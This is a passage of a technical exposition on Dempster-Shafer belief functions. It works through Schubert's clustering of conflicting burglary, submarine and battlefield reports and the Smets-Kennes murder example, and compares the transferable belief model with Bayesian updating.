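The pignistic probability, which divides mass on several groups equally among them, satisfies all the conditions that can arise. It gives report 1 a weight of 0.82 in {1, 4} and 0.18 in {2, 3}, and report 2 weights of 0.41 and 0.59 in the same two groups. These weights add up to 1 for each report, whereas Schubert's add up to 0.83 for report 1 and 0.68 for report 2, so his formula discards part of the evidence even after the falsity discount.

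### What the police can now conclude

After both discounts, the four reports have these masses in each group:

| Report | Mass in {2, 3} | Mass in {1, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| 1, brown-haired outsider | 0.078 | 0.586 |
| 2, brown-haired insider | 0.231 | 0.133 |
| 3, red-haired man | 0.194 | 0.122 |
| 4, brown-haired man | 0.194 | 0.271 |

Dempster's rule combines all four within each group. The next table compares the results with those from the best sorting alone. Each cell gives the belief, then the plausibility.

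| Group and description | Best sorting alone | After both discounts |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 3}: brown-haired insider | 0.483, 0.690 | 0.190, 0.823 |
| {2, 3}: brown-haired outsider | 0, 0.207 | 0.054, 0.687 |
| {2, 3}: brown-haired | 0.483, 0.690 | 0.366, 0.877 |
| {2, 3}: red-haired | 0.310, 0.517 | 0.123, 0.634 |
| {1, 4}: brown-haired outsider | 0.800, 1 | 0.530, 0.905 |
| {1, 4}: brown-haired | 0.900, 1 | 0.689, 0.962 |
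| {1, 4}: red-haired | 0, 0.100 | 0.038, 0.311 |

The evidence still supports a brown-haired outsider in {1, 4}, but less strongly. Most of the support for an insider in {2, 3} disappears. The burglar in {2, 3} probably had brown hair, but it is unclear whether he worked at the shop.

Nearly all of the fall in belief from 0.483 to 0.190 comes from reducing report 2's own mass from 0.7 to 0.231. The falsity discount lowers the belief to 0.382, the second discount on reports 2 and 3 lowers it to 0.195, and bringing in reports 1 and 4 lowers it only to 0.190. Schubert instead attributes the fall to the possibility that report 1, which describes an outsider, belongs in {2, 3}.

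The formula for the second discount is weakly justified, but the choice of formula has only a modest effect on the results. With pignistic weights, the belief in a brown-haired insider in {2, 3} rises from 0.19 to 0.24, and the belief in a brown-haired outsider in {1, 4} rises from 0.53 to 0.57.

### Matching groups to shops

The police still have to decide which group concerns which shop. Reports 1 and 3 each name a shop, so the combined masses contain some information about this. Leaving out the descriptions of the burglar gives:

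| Group | One Baker Street | Two Baker Street | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 0.0539 | 0.1229 | 0.8232 |
| {1, 4} | 0.5298 | 0.0380 | 0.4322 |

On its own, {2, 3} could easily concern either shop. Schubert therefore considers both groups together and requires them to concern different shops, so if {1, 4} is about One, {2, 3} must be about Two.

The article makes a mistake at this step. It repeats the first group's masses for the second group and then reports a belief of 0.684 that {2, 3} is about Two and {1, 4} is about One. The repeated masses cannot have produced that figure, since two identical groups would give both matchings the same belief, 0.155. The masses in the table come from the article's own belief intervals for the two groups. With these, the products that support Schubert's matching are:

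0.1229 × 0.5298 + 0.1229 × 0.4322 + 0.8232 × 0.5298 = 0.554

The conflict, which arises when both groups are matched to the same shop, is 0.033. Dividing 0.554 by 0.967 gives a belief of 0.573, and the plausibility is 0.941. The opposite matching has a belief of only 0.059, so Schubert's conclusion still holds, with somewhat less support. Most of that support comes from {1, 4}, which is strongly linked to One and so leaves Two for the other group.

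### How many burglaries were there?

The investigator's probability of 0.4 for a second burglary has so far helped to choose the sorting, but the reports have not changed it. Schubert (1995), in *Finding a Posterior Domain Probability Distribution by Specifying Nonspecific Evidence*, uses the twice-discounted reports to update it. In his method, each report supports the existence of its group's event to the degree that it supports anything. A group's total support is therefore the mass that its combined mass function does not assign to Θ, which is 0.4893 for {2, 3} and 0.7268 for {1, 4}.

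A group might also be a mistake, with none of the reports belonging to it. The support for this is the product of all four masses against membership. For {2, 3} it is 0.634 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.155 = 0.017, which lowers the group's support to 0.4808. For {1, 4} it is 0, because reports 1 and 4 have no mass against membership.

Combining the two groups gives evidence about the number of burglaries:

| Claim | Calculation | Mass |
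|---|---|---|
| At least two | 0.4808 × 0.7268 | 0.3494 |
| At least one | 0.4808 × 0.2732 + 0.5192 × 0.7268 | 0.5087 |
| No information | 0.5192 × 0.2732 | 0.1418 |

The 0.3494 support for "at least two" burglaries contradicts the investigator's 0.6 for a single burglary, so the conflict with the prior is 0.6 × 0.3494 = 0.2097. After rescaling by 1 − 0.2097 = 0.7903, two burglaries have a probability of 0.4/0.7903 = 0.5061 and one has 0.4939. Schubert concludes that two burglaries are slightly preferable.

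All the method's evidence has the form "at least so many", so it can never make two burglaries less probable relative to one. The narrow preference for two also depends on using every report twice. Report 1 adds to the support for both groups, although its witness described only one burglary, and Dempster's rule multiplies the two totals as if they were independent. If each report counts only in the group where the best sorting put it, with the same discounts, the mass on "at least two" falls to 0.241. The probability of a second burglary is then 0.47, so a single burglary is slightly more likely.

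## Unlabelled submarine and army reports

The problem in the Baker Street burglaries also arises, on a larger scale, in military intelligence. In 1980 the Swedish navy spent several weeks hunting what it later judged to be two foreign submarines near the country's largest naval base. Reports of intruders kept arriving for more than a decade. They peaked at about 1,000 a year between 1986 and 1988, according to *Applying Data Mining and Machine Learning Techniques to Submarine Intelligence Analysis* (Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson, 1997). Most came from civilians who had seen something in the water. A report gave a time and a place, and sometimes a speed, a heading or a type of submarine. When several similar submarines were operating at once, a report did not indicate which one it was about.

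Schubert devised the metaconflict to sort these reports into groups, one for each submarine. The burglary witnesses contradicted each other about hair colour, but two submarine reports can conflict even when they describe the submarine identically, if no submarine could have travelled from one place to the other in time.

### How a journey becomes a conflict

*Beslutsstödssystemet Dezzy*, by Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson, describes the calculation in Dezzy, the prototype they built for Swedish analysts. For each pair of reports, Dezzy finds the shortest route by water around islands and shallows and calculates the speed it requires. The higher that speed, the more mass Dezzy assigns to the claim that no submarine made the trip. It adds further mass to this claim if a sensor between the two positions gave no signal. The lack of a signal is not proof, because sensors can miss targets in shallow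 water and their range depends on the weather and the water temperature, as Bergsten and Schubert (1993) note in *Dempster's Rule for Evidence Ordered in a Complete Directed Acyclic Graph*.

Suppose report A has a mass of 0.8 and report B, two hours later and 30 kilometres away by water, has a mass of 0.6. The trip requires 15 kilometres an hour, and the analyst puts 0.5 against a submarine managing that. A sensor on the route detects 40 per cent of passing submarines and was silent, which puts 0.4 against the trip. The combined mass against it is:

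q = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

If both reports are right and nothing made the trip, there cannot have been only one submarine. The conflict between the reports is therefore:

k = 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336

An analyst who is certain that there was only one submarine has to conclude that some of the evidence is wrong. Dividing the remaining products by 0.664 gives:

| With one submarine | Belief | Plausibility |
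|---|---|---|
| Both reports are true | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Only A is true | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Only B is true | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Both are false | 0 | 0.12 |

An analyst who allows for one or two submarines can put the reports in separate groups. Separating them gives a lower metaconflict than keeping them in one group, unless the prior probability of a single submarine is above 0.60.

The sensor's mass of 0.4 against the trip corresponds exactly to a Bayesian likelihood ratio of 0.6, because silence is 0.6 times as probable if a submarine passed as if none did. The mass for speed has no such derivation and depends on the analyst's judgement. Adding more silent sensors also requires care, because the same water conditions could have made them all miss the submarine.

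The masses on the reports themselves are harder to defend. They come from grading how far to trust each report, and a Swedish government commission concluded in 1995 that it could not separate the credible observations from the rest. The sorting is sensitive to these masses. Halving both in the example cuts the conflict from 0.336 to 0.084.

Once the reports are in groups, the analyst wants the track of each submarine. Any report may be false, so ten reports allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tracks. Bergsten and Schubert often had fewer than ten reports of current interest, but combining them step by step was still too slow. Their algorithm calculates each track's plausibility directly. It multiplies together 1−p for each report the track leaves out and 1−q for each leg of the track, then divides by 1−k. For the track through both A and B, this is 0.3/0.664 = 0.45, as in the table.

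### From four reports to two thousand

Schubert's original search, which moves one report at a time, sorted 31 reports into five groups in 1.9 seconds. For 127 reports and seven groups, it would have taken an estimated 76 days. Much of the computation is recalculating the conflict of a whole group after every possible move.

Schubert, in *Fast Dempster-Shafer Clustering Using a Neural Network Structure*, avoids this by using only conflicts between pairs. For a fixed number of groups, minimizing the metaconflict is the same as minimizing the sum of −log(1−cᵢ), where cᵢ is the conflict in group i. The shortcut replaces each term with a sum over pairs:

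−log(1−cᵢ) ≈ sum of −log(1−sⱼ·sₖ) over all contradictory pairs j, k in group i

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the masses of the two reports. The computer calculates each pair's term once and never has to combine a whole group during the search.

In the Baker Street example, the shortcut finds the same best sorting, but it overstates the conflict among reports that all contradict one another. For reports 1, 2 and 3 together, it gives a conflict of 0.867 instead of 0.788, so the sorting {3} and {1, 2, 4} rises from fifth place to third.

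Schubert describes the error as a slight overestimate. But with nonspecific reports, the shortcut can also give a conflict of 0 when the reports do conflict. Suppose three reports on one vehicle are "tank or carrier", "carrier or truck" and "tank or truck", each with a mass of 0.8. Any two of them are compatible, so the pairwise conflict is 0. The three cannot all be true, so their actual conflict is 0.8³ = 0.512.

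The neural network is a grid of neurons with a row for each report and a column for each group. A neuron's output is the degree to which its report belongs to its group, and neurons for contradictory reports in the same column inhibit each other. The network needs no training because the conflicts between reports set its weights. It was much faster than the original search on large problems but less accurate. *A Neural Network and Iterative Optimization Hybrid for Dempster-Shafer Clustering* therefore used the network's answer as the starting point for the original search. For 63 reports, this reduced the average metaconflict from 0.398 to 0.090 and took only 11 seconds longer.

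In *Dempster-Shafer clustering using Potts spin mean field theory*, Bengtsson and Schubert then used the Potts model from the physics of magnets, in which each atom has a spin that can take one of several states. They treat each report as a spin, its group as the spin's state, and the total pairwise conflict within groups as the energy. At a high "temperature", every report belongs about equally to every group. The program lowers the temperature in steps until each report has settled in one group.

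The following table gives the average running time and the average metaconflict left at the end, over ten runs on a 150 MHz computer.

| Reports and groups | One move at a time | Neural network | Potts spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 in 5 | 1.9 s, 0.003 | 30 s, 0.076 | 0.46 s, 0 |
| 63 in 6 | 288 s, 0.097 | 109 s, 0.398 | 1.9 s, 0.115 |
| 127 in 7 | 76 days (estimate) | 618 s, 0.856 | 8.8 s, 0.116 |
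| 511 in 9 | | | 254 s, 0.122 |
| 1,023 in 10 | | | 1,290 s, 0.610 |
| 2,047 in 11 | | | 6,630 s, 0.814 |

A metaconflict of 0.814 builds up over eleven groups, so it need not mean that the grouping failed. Bengtsson and Schubert prefer to divide the conflict in an average group by the number of reports in it. For the largest problem this gives a mean of 0.0008 and a median of 0.0024, although they print these as 0.8 and 2.4 per cent, which is ten times too high. This measure makes results for large problems look better than they are, because with 186 reports in a group it could not exceed 0.0054 even if the conflict were total.

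Counting contradictions is a fairer test, and the method still does well on it. The median result leaves a conflict of about 0.44 in each group, roughly what two contradictory pairs of average strength would cause. A random group of 186 reports would contain about 710 contradictory pairs.

The test does not measure whether the groups are correct. It uses one report for every non-empty subset of K hypotheses, and the task is to sort the reports into K groups. A sorting without conflict always exists, since the reports that include hypothesis 1 can go in the first group, the remaining reports that include 2 in the second, and so on. But a report on {1, 2} fits either of the first two groups, so many different sortings have no conflict. None of them is the correct one, because the reports do not describe real events.

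### Counting vehicles in a simulated battle

In *Conflict-based Force Aggregation*, Cantwell, Schubert and Walter tested the Potts method on a simulation with a known correct answer. Two companies, each with 17 vehicles, met near a small town, and the simulated observers produced 356 reports in 13 minutes. Fourteen blue vehicles and eight red ones came into view.

Two reports conflict if one vehicle would have had to travel too fast to cause both. The conflict is at most 0.01 for required speeds up to 22 metres per second, about 0.5 at 23.5, and 1 at 25. Incompatible vehicle types give a conflict of 1, and opposite headings within a few seconds of each other also create conflict. The program increases the number of groups until the remaining conflict falls below a threshold.

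The method found ten blue vehicles where there were 14, and nine red ones where there were eight. Cantwell and colleagues explain that ten vehicles were enough to account for all the blue reports. Low conflict had the same weakness in the Baker Street case. If two identical carriers drive along the same road, a report of the first and a later report of the second may fit a single carrier. Eight vehicles could also have explained the red reports, but only with more conflict than the threshold allowed. The published results compare the totals and do not give the number of reports assigned to the wrong vehicle.

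### Matching groups to military units

The next step, force aggregation, combines vehicles into platoons and platoons into companies. It compares each group with templates, such as five tanks for a tank platoon. In the simulated battle, Cantwell and colleagues' program recognized two platoons on each side. For example, it matched four tanks and an unspecified tracked vehicle to a red tank platoon. It did not assign two blue carriers to any unit.

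A template can also show that a report is in the wrong group when pairwise conflicts cannot. For example, six tanks are too many for a platoon of five, even though no two of the tank reports conflict. In *Reliable Force Aggregation Using a Refined Evidence Specification from Dempster-Shafer Clustering*, Schubert therefore sorts the reports twice. After the first sorting, he uses the credibility formula that weighted the burglary reports to select a core of reports that clearly belong to each group. The program chooses the template that best fits each core, then sorts the other reports again, with a penalty for any that the template has no room for.

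Schubert's example uses letters for the vehicle types, here called tanks, carriers and launchers. The template has four tanks, two carriers and two launchers. The core contains two tanks, two carriers, one launcher and one vehicle that is either a tank or a launcher. Four reports remain outside the core.

| Report outside the core | Vehicles reported outside the core, of these types | Places left for these types | Mass against staying |
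|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One tank | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One tank or carrier | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Two launchers | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The mass is the share of the reported vehicles that do not fit. "Tank or carrier" covers three of the vehicles outside the core but has room for only two, so one of the three does not fit and the mass is 1/3. The article's table swaps the values for the carrier and the tank, and also swaps 1/3 and 1/2, but the article's formula gives the masses shown here.

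In the second sorting, a mass m becomes a penalty of −log(1−m), and the program recalculates the masses whenever a report joins the core. It can still fail to detect that a unit is full. If the tank and the "tank or carrier" both join, all eight places are taken, but the formula still puts only 1/2 against the two launchers because it includes the limit for launchers but not the limit for the whole unit. Schubert concludes that the second sorting leaves fewer reports misplaced, but the article supports this with the example, not with measured error rates.

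A later version, in Schubert's *Evidential Force Aggregation*, allows reports that are nonspecific about both type and number. A report may, for example, assign a mass of 0.6 to "one or two vehicles, each a tank or a carrier". The program scores each template against every combination of the reports' claims and weights the scores by mass.

### Splitting a report into simple parts

The pairwise shortcut works for simple support functions, but a report with several focal sets has no single claim to compare with another report's. Schubert's 2008 extension therefore first uses a decomposition by Smets to split such reports into simple parts.

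Suppose an observer puts 0.4 on "tank or carrier", 0.4 on "carrier or truck" and 0.2 on the whole frame. Two simple support functions of 2/3 on the two pairs come close to this, but combining them puts 4/9 on "carrier", which the observer never singled out. A third part has to remove it. This part is an inverse simple support function, which has negative mass on its set and more than 1 on the frame:

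m({carrier}) = −0.8, m(Θ) = 1.8

Combining all three parts by Dempster's rule gives back the observer's masses exactly. The negative part is a calculating device, and no report consists of a negative part alone. The conflict between a negative part and an ordinary part is also negative, which lowers the total conflict in a group.

The parts of one report must stay in the same group, but grouping by conflict alone may separate them. Track A in Blackman's example, which is split evenly between two target types, is an extreme case. The decomposition requires some mass on the frame, so suppose we first discount the track by 1 per cent. It then splits into two simple support functions of 0.98, one for each type, which conflict almost completely. Schubert counteracts this by adding weights of attraction between parts of the same report. The attraction depends only on where the parts came from,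 so it gives no evidence about whether two different reports belong together.

The extension keeps the pairwise shortcut, which negative masses can make less accurate. If a second observer puts 0.5 on "tank", the true conflict with the first is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but adding up the weights for the separate parts gives only 0.07.

### Scoring pairs and leaving membership open

When an analyst already has a list of tracks and receives a list of new observations, each observation goes with at most one track and each track with at most one observation. Ayoun and Smets score such pairings by their conflict. Denœux and colleagues give a more general method in *Optimal Object Association in the Dempster-Shafer Framework* (2014). Each possible pair has a mass α in favour of a match and a mass β against it. An assignment's plausibility is the product of 1−β for every pair it matches and 1−α for every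 pair it does not. The best assignment is therefore the one with the highest product, over its matched pairs, of:

(1−β) / (1−α)

Standard algorithms find this optimum quickly, whereas the metaconflict search can get stuck at a suboptimal answer. The method also makes the role of positive evidence explicit. If all the evidence is against matches, every α is 0, no ratio exceeds 1, and leaving everything unmatched is at least as plausible as any match.

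Evidential clustering instead addresses reports that may fit two groups about equally well. Denœux and Marie-Hélène Masson introduced a method in 2004 that gives every object a mass function over sets of clusters, so that "cluster 1 or 2" can have its own mass. The conflict between two objects' mass functions is the support for their being in different clusters. The method adjusts all the masses together until these conflicts match the measured dissimilarities between the objects as closely as possible.

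The evidence about membership on Baker Street already has this form. For report 2, the masses are 0.42 on {2, 3}, 0.24 on {1, 4} and 0.33 on "either". For report 4, they are 0.16 on {1, 4} and 0.84 on "either". The two conflict only if report 2 belongs to {2, 3} and report 4 to {1, 4}, and the product of those masses is 0.07. The plausibility that the two reports belong together is therefore 0.93, although the best sorting separates them.

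### Summing over the possible assignments

Bayesian data association, the standard approach in target tracking, calculates a probability for every complete assignment of reports to targets. For each match it needs the probability d that a sensor detects the target, the probability density g of a report at that position if the target caused it, and the density f of false reports. Compared with treating the target as missed and the report as false, a match multiplies the probability of an assignment by:

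d·g / [(1−d)·f]

The density g requires a model of how targets move. If new targets can appear, the method also needs a prior for how often they do.

Suppose two known submarines, A and B, could have caused two new reports. Report 1 has a ratio of 5 with A and 3 with B. Report 2 has a ratio of 1 with A and is too far away to have come from B.

| Assignment | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports are false | 1 | 0.08 |
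| 1 is from A, 2 is false | 5 | 0.38 |
| 1 is from B, 2 is false | 3 | 0.23 |
| 2 is from A, 1 is false | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 is from B, 2 is from A | 3 | 0.23 |

In the most probable assignment, report 1 comes from submarine A. But it comes from B in two others, whose probabilities total 0.46, so report 1 is more likely to have come from B than from A. Joint probabilistic data association uses such sums to update each track. Multiple hypothesis tracking, which Donald Reid proposed in 1979, keeps the leading assignments and uses later reports to choose among them.

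Denœux and colleagues' most plausible assignment would match the most probable one here if their ratios had the same values, because both methods multiply one ratio per match. The methods differ in where the ratios come from and in whether they sum over the alternative assignments. The Bayesian result can depend heavily on its ratios. If the ratios above assume a detection probability of 0.5, raising it to 0.8 quadruples each one. The best assignment then gives report 1 to B and report 2 to A, with a probability of 0.56.

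Cantwell and colleagues considered a Bayesian method for recognizing army units and admitted that their own method was inferior in several respects, since it ignores how common each type of unit is and how likely a vehicle is to escape detection. They objected to the Bayesian method because the chance of detection varies with the sensor, the weather and the terrain, which is a real obstacle. They also argued that the probability of the data does not cancel out, because each way of grouping the vehicles treats different vehicles as the data. This is a problem for a method that scores one unit at a time, but data association avoids it by comparing complete assignments, which must all account for the same reports.

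They did not run a Bayesian method on their 356 reports, so their vehicle counts of ten and nine cannot be compared with Bayesian ones. In their experience, there are usually several groupings of roughly equal quality, and choosing one to show the commander is more or less arbitrary. Adding up the groupings would at least show the commander which conclusions most of them share.

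## The murder of Mr Jones: two male suspects and an alibi

In the jaundice case, Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule gave the same answer once the doctor supplied a full prior. In 1994 Philippe Smets and Robert Kennes published a murder case in which part of the prior is missing and the two methods give different answers. Yager and Liu reprinted the article in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007).

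A gang leader known as Big Boss wants Mr Jones dead and has three people in the waiting room: Peter, Paul and Mary. Big Boss throws a die to choose the killer's sex, with an even number meaning a woman and an odd number a man. A judge later learns all this, but not how the die fell. The judge also has no idea how Big Boss would have chosen between the two men. The die therefore supports the men only as a pair:

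m({Mary}) = 0.5, m({Peter, Paul}) = 0.5

The judge then learns that Peter was at the police station at the time of the murder. In the story, Peter would certainly have gone there to get a perfect alibi if Big Boss had not picked him. So Peter has the alibi exactly when he is innocent and, unlike in the three prisoners problem, the judge doesn't have to account for how the news arrived.

| Method | Mary | Paul |
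|---|---|---|
| Dempster conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bayes, with an even split between the men | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Envelope conditioning | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |

Dempster conditioning moves the whole 0.5 from the pair to Paul. There is no conflict, so Mary keeps her 0.5. The Bayesian calculation first gives each man 0.25. The alibi removes Peter's share, and rescaling the remaining 0.5 and 0.25 gives 2/3 for Mary and 1/3 for Paul.

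### How Big Boss chooses between the men

Let t be the probability that Big Boss picks Paul when the die calls for a man. Paul's prior probability is then 0.5t, and the alibi gives:

P(Mary | Peter is innocent) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5t) = 1 / (1+t)

With an even split (t = 1/2), the probability that Mary is guilty is 2/3. It is 1/2 if Big Boss would always have picked Paul (t = 1) and 1 if Big Boss would always have picked Peter (t = 0). Envelope conditioning allows every value of t, so it gives the whole range from 1/2 to 1.

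Dempster conditioning gives the same figure as a Bayesian who is certain that Big Boss would never have picked Peter. Smets and Kennes accept this but deny that their model assumes such certainty, because the model contains no t. They think that once we know Peter is innocent, it no longer matters that he could have been the killer.

Peter was certain to have an alibi if Mary was the killer, but had only a probability t of having one if the killer was a man. A Bayesian therefore treats the alibi as evidence that Mary was the killer, unless t is 1. This does not require assuming that the two male suspects were equally likely to be guilty.

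The even split is also easier to defend than Smets and Kennes suggest. A Bayesian who is unsure about t can use its average value in the formula, and that average is 1/2 for any opinion that treats the two men alike. This doesn't require believing that Big Boss tossed a coin. Smets and Kennes also support the even split themselves when they argue that the odds on a man should be the same whether Peter or Paul turns out to have the alibi. In a Bayesian analysis, this holds only if t = 1/2. It also holds under Dempster conditioning, which gives the whole 0.5 to whichever man remains.

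Suppose the police toss a coin to decide which man to investigate, and that man has an alibi. If Mary is the killer, either man would have had one. If the killer is a man, the coin picks the innocent man half the time, however Big Boss chooses between the two. Over many such murders, Mary would be guilty in two thirds of the cases where the man investigated had an alibi. Dempster conditioning still gives 1/2, because it always transfers the men's entire mass of 0.5 to the man the police did not investigate.

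Smets and Kennes defend their answer by replacing the die with a pack of 52 cards, in which a red card means Mary and a black card means a man. They ask how many cards would make Paul the killer. An analyst who uses envelope conditioning would say "somewhere between 0 and 26". Smets and Kennes reject this answer because none of the cards has Paul's name on it. They would regard the problem as different if an unknown proportion of the black cards named Paul.

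This is a reasonable objection to treating t as a hidden fact about the world. It is weaker against a Bayesian who uses t to describe the judge's own uncertainty, which exists whether or not the cards have names on them.

### Belief without a hidden probability

Smets called his theory the transferable belief model because learning a fact transfers mass from a set to the part of it that is still possible. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) separates two levels. A person holds and revises beliefs at the credal level (from the Latin for "I believe") and uses them to make decisions at the pignistic level (from the Latin for "wager").

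Beliefs at the credal level are masses with no underlying probability function, so the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} is not the sum of two unknown probabilities. Smets does not use the family of compatible probability functions when updating beliefs.

Smets considers a witness who says that a murderer was a man and who is reliable with probability 0.7. Someone who starts with even odds on the murderer's sex would calculate the probability that the murderer was a man as 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets calls the 0.7 the justified part and the 0.15 the random part. The random part would matter only if the murderer were a random draw from a population that was half male. The transferable belief model keeps only the justified part.

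For decisions, however, Smets accepts the usual argument that coherent bets must follow a probability function. He therefore converts the masses into pignistic probabilities by dividing each mass equally among the suspects it covers. Before the alibi, the probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for each man, as in the Bayesian analysis.

Equal division follows from the requirement that converting two mass functions to betting probabilities and then averaging them should give the same result as averaging first and then converting. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two friends will visit, and the host can buy only one of cola, wine and beer. The first friend will want wine or beer, and the host knows nothing about the second friend's tastes. The betting probability of cola is 0 for the first friend and 1/3 for the second, so the average is 1/6. With equal division, averaging the mass functions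 before converting also gives 1/6. Rescaling the plausibilities to add up to 1 fails the requirement, because it gives 1/6 if the host converts first and 1/5 if the host averages first. Smets shows that equal division is the only conversion that always meets the requirement, provided that the names of the options make no difference and impossible options get 0.

The result still depends on the list of options, which Smets calls the betting frame. In one of Smets and Kennes's examples, someone gives "John will come tonight" a betting probability of 4/9 when the only alternative is that John stays away. Splitting John's coming into two options, according to whether an unrelated proposition of unknown truth is true, gives each option 7/27, for a total of 14/27. Only one mass function fits both sets of odds. It assigns 2/9 to John coming, 3/9 to John staying away and 4/9 to the set containing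 both possibilities.

Smets and Kennes can therefore work out a person's masses from bets alone by varying the list. But the probability that John will come rises from 0.44 to 0.52 even though nobody has learned anything about John. This is the usual objection to equal splits, and the transferable belief model avoids it for beliefs but not for bets.

### Betting before and after the alibi

The judge's odds on Mary depend on when the judge sets them. Suppose that before hearing of the alibi, the judge agrees to a bet on Mary that is called off if Peter is the killer. The pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for Paul, so the fair odds give Mary 2/3. If the judge instead sets the odds after hearing of the alibi, Dempster conditioning comes first and leaves a belief mass of 0.5 on each of Mary and Paul, so the fair odds give Mary 1/2.

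Smets and Kennes regard these as different bets. In the first, Peter might still be guilty, whereas in the second, the judge knows he is innocent and has revised their beliefs accordingly. They cite Frank Ramsey, who noted that the odds someone would accept on a bet valid only if Q is true need not equal the odds they would accept after becoming certain of Q.

The usual objection to such a difference is the Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair one at a time but together lose money whatever happens. Smets and Kennes discuss one such set, which they credit to P. Garbolino. An example from Smets illustrates the problem. A power plant guard sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one means circuit C is in one of two states, and the other means circuit D is in one of three states. The guard's betting probability is 1/2 for each state of C and 1/3 for each state of D. According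 to the manual's next page, C is in its first state exactly when D is.

With Garbolino's stakes, the guard pays $0.45 for a ticket worth $1 if C is in its first state, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if D is in its second or third. Each price is below the guard's own valuation. But exactly one ticket will win, so the guard pays $1.05 in total and gets back only $1.

Smets and Kennes reply that a guard who knows about the link must settle on one list of options before betting. With two options the second ticket is worth only $0.50, and with three the first is worth only $0.33, so the guard will refuse one of them, which answers the objection. A guard who bought both tickets before turning the page loses five cents, but a Bayesian who didn't know that two events were linked could also lose money.

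A Dutch book that uses the alibi is harder to answer. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, the philosopher Ian Hacking was the first to point out that reaching new odds without Bayesian conditioning does not by itself expose a person to a Dutch book. But a bookmaker can plan bets against someone who follows a non-Bayesian rule fixed in advance, such as the transferable belief model.

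The bookmaker first sells the judge two tickets at the judge's odds. One costs $16 and pays $24 if Mary is the killer, but is refunded if Peter is. The other costs $3 and pays $4 if Peter is innocent. If the alibi turns up, the bookmaker buys a $24 ticket on Mary from the judge for $12, which the judge now considers a fair price.

| Killer | Ticket on Mary, bought for $16 | Ticket on Mary, sold for $12 | Ticket on Peter's innocence | Total |
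|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | +$8 | −$12 | +$1 | −$3 |
| Paul | −$16 | +$12 | +$1 | −$3 |
| Peter | refund | no sale | −$3 | −$3 |

Smets and Kennes say that nobody can construct such a book, because a set of bets can't treat the alibi as unknown in some cases and known in others. Once the judge knows about it, every bet has to take it into account. But the bookmaker's scheme respects this, since the judge bought the first two tickets when the alibi was unknown and priced the third when it was known. To avoid the loss, the judge would have to refuse the last trade despite considering it fair. Quoting odds of 1/2 for the refundable bet from the start would not help, because they would be inconsistent with a price of 1/2 for Mary and 3/4 for Peter's innocence.

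The loss doesn't prove that a judge who placed no earlier bets is wrong to believe in Mary's guilt to degree 1/2. But Smets and Kennes can't dismiss the loss as a problem only for gamblers, since they say that betting behaviour gives their model its meaning.

### Three soldiers and an empty post

The alibi shows that Peter was not the killer, which is different from showing that Big Boss could not have picked him. Smets had already separated these two kinds of information with an example about an army camp. The camp has three posts but only one guard. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random, and each soldier has decided in advance where to go if picked. The first will choose post 1 or 2, the second may choose any post, and the third will choose post 1. An attacker knows all this but doesn't know whom the officer picked. The attacker's masses are therefore 1/3 on {post 1}, 1/3 on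 {post 1, post 2} and 1/3 on {post 1, post 2, post 3}.

In one version, post 2 was closed beforehand and the soldiers knew it. The first soldier would have gone to post 1, and the second to post 1 or 3. In the other version, post 2 was open, but the attacker looked and found it empty. Dempster conditioning represents the second version. In this camp, both versions give post 1 a belief of 2/3 and a plausibility of 1.

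The two cases lead to different beliefs when the attacker also learns that the second soldier had decided not to choose post 3 if the first chose post 1. If post 2 was closed, the first soldier must have chosen post 1, so the second did too, and the guard is certainly at post 1. If post 2 was merely found empty, the first soldier may have chosen it and not been picked. The second soldier could then be at post 3, so the belief in post 1 stays at 2/3.

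The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in 1983 to the assumption that a discovery like the empty post leaves the probabilities behind the evidence unchanged. The officer picked each soldier with probability 1/3, but an empty post 2 is more likely with some soldiers than with others. If each soldier chose evenly among the posts he was willing to guard, Bayes' rule gives:

| Soldier picked | Where he could be if post 2 is empty | Probability that post 2 is empty | Probability of this soldier, given that it is |
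|---|---|---|---|
| First | Post 1 | 1/2 | 3/13 = 0.23 |
| Second | Post 1 or 3 | 2/3 | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| Third | Post 1 | 1 | 6/13 = 0.46 |

The probability that the guard is at post 1 is 3/13 + 2/13 + 6/13 = 11/13, or about 0.85. If post 2 had been closed beforehand, the three soldiers would still be equally likely and the probability would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

Smets replies that the model assigns no probabilities to the soldiers' choices, so it gives no basis for revising the chances of who was picked. The number of choices that the discovery eliminates for each soldier is therefore irrelevant.

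But Levi's objection doesn't depend on the soldiers choosing evenly between posts. The third soldier never goes to post 2, so finding it empty can't make him less likely, whatever the others do, and it makes him more likely if either of them ever goes there. The two methods would lead to almost the same bet here, because the pignistic probability of post 1 is also 5/6. The belief of 2/3 is riskier if the attacker treats it as a guaranteed minimum. If the first soldier always chose post 2 and the second always chose post 3, an empty post 2 would leave post 1 with a probability of only 1/2, which is the lower limit that envelope conditioning gives.

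Smets and Kennes later changed the example so that the third soldier always goes to post 2. Finding post 2 empty then rules him out, and rescaling raises each of the other two soldiers from 1/3 to 1/2. The belief in post 1 is 1/2 and its pignistic probability is 3/4, while Bayes' rule gives 5/7 if each soldier is equally likely to choose any post open to him. This version makes the reply to Levi look less principled, because the model now uses the empty post to eliminate one soldier but not to compare the other two.

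Smets illustrated the distinction again with a piece of electrical equipment in which one circuit has failed. Factory A paints its circuits green, and factory B paints its circuits white or pink. If a sensor reports that the broken circuit isn't pink, Smets leaves the belief that it came from factory A unchanged, on the grounds that colour has nothing to do with failure. He accepts that Bayesian conditioning would be right if someone had drawn the circuit at random.

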